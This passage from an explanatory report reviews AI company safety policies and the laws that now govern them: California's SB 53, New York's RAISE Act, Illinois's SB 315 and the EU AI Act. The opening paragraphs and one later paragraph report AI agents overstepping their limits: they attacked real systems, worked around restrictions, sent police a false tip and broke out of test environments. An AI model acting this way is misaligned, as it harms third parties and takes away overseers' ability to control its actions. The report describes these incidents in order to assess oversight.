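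The summer's break-ins led to further changes. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which is closer to what ARC Evals had in mind than anything the companies had done before. But the companies slowed down after models had attacked real systems, and the original idea was to stop before that happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in the models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

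In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably made some tests less realistic and slowed its researchers, but it came late. Fortune reported that in July one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

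These decisions show that safety staff can influence a company when the evidence is clear and the remedy delays work by weeks or months. None required a company to give up a leading position or abandon a line of development, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required either.

### What the laws require

ARC Evals hoped that experience with voluntary policies would help governments write better rules, and to some extent it has. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe such policies as a basis for the new AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

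California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The law lets each company decide which abilities are too dangerous and which protections are good enough. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

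New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban, so companies still decide whether their models are safe enough to release.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety framework. But if the auditor only checks whether the company followed that framework, a company with a modest framework will pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

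The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the most power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Most of the leading companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must not go ahead if a model fails them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

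These powers have not yet been seriously tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had broken out of test environments. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

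Making a voluntary policy legally binding can also give a company a reason to promise less in the document that regulators enforce. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the scaling policy's more ambitious promises, such as delaying a highly capable model when Anthropic is clearly ahead. California could still fine the company for materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.
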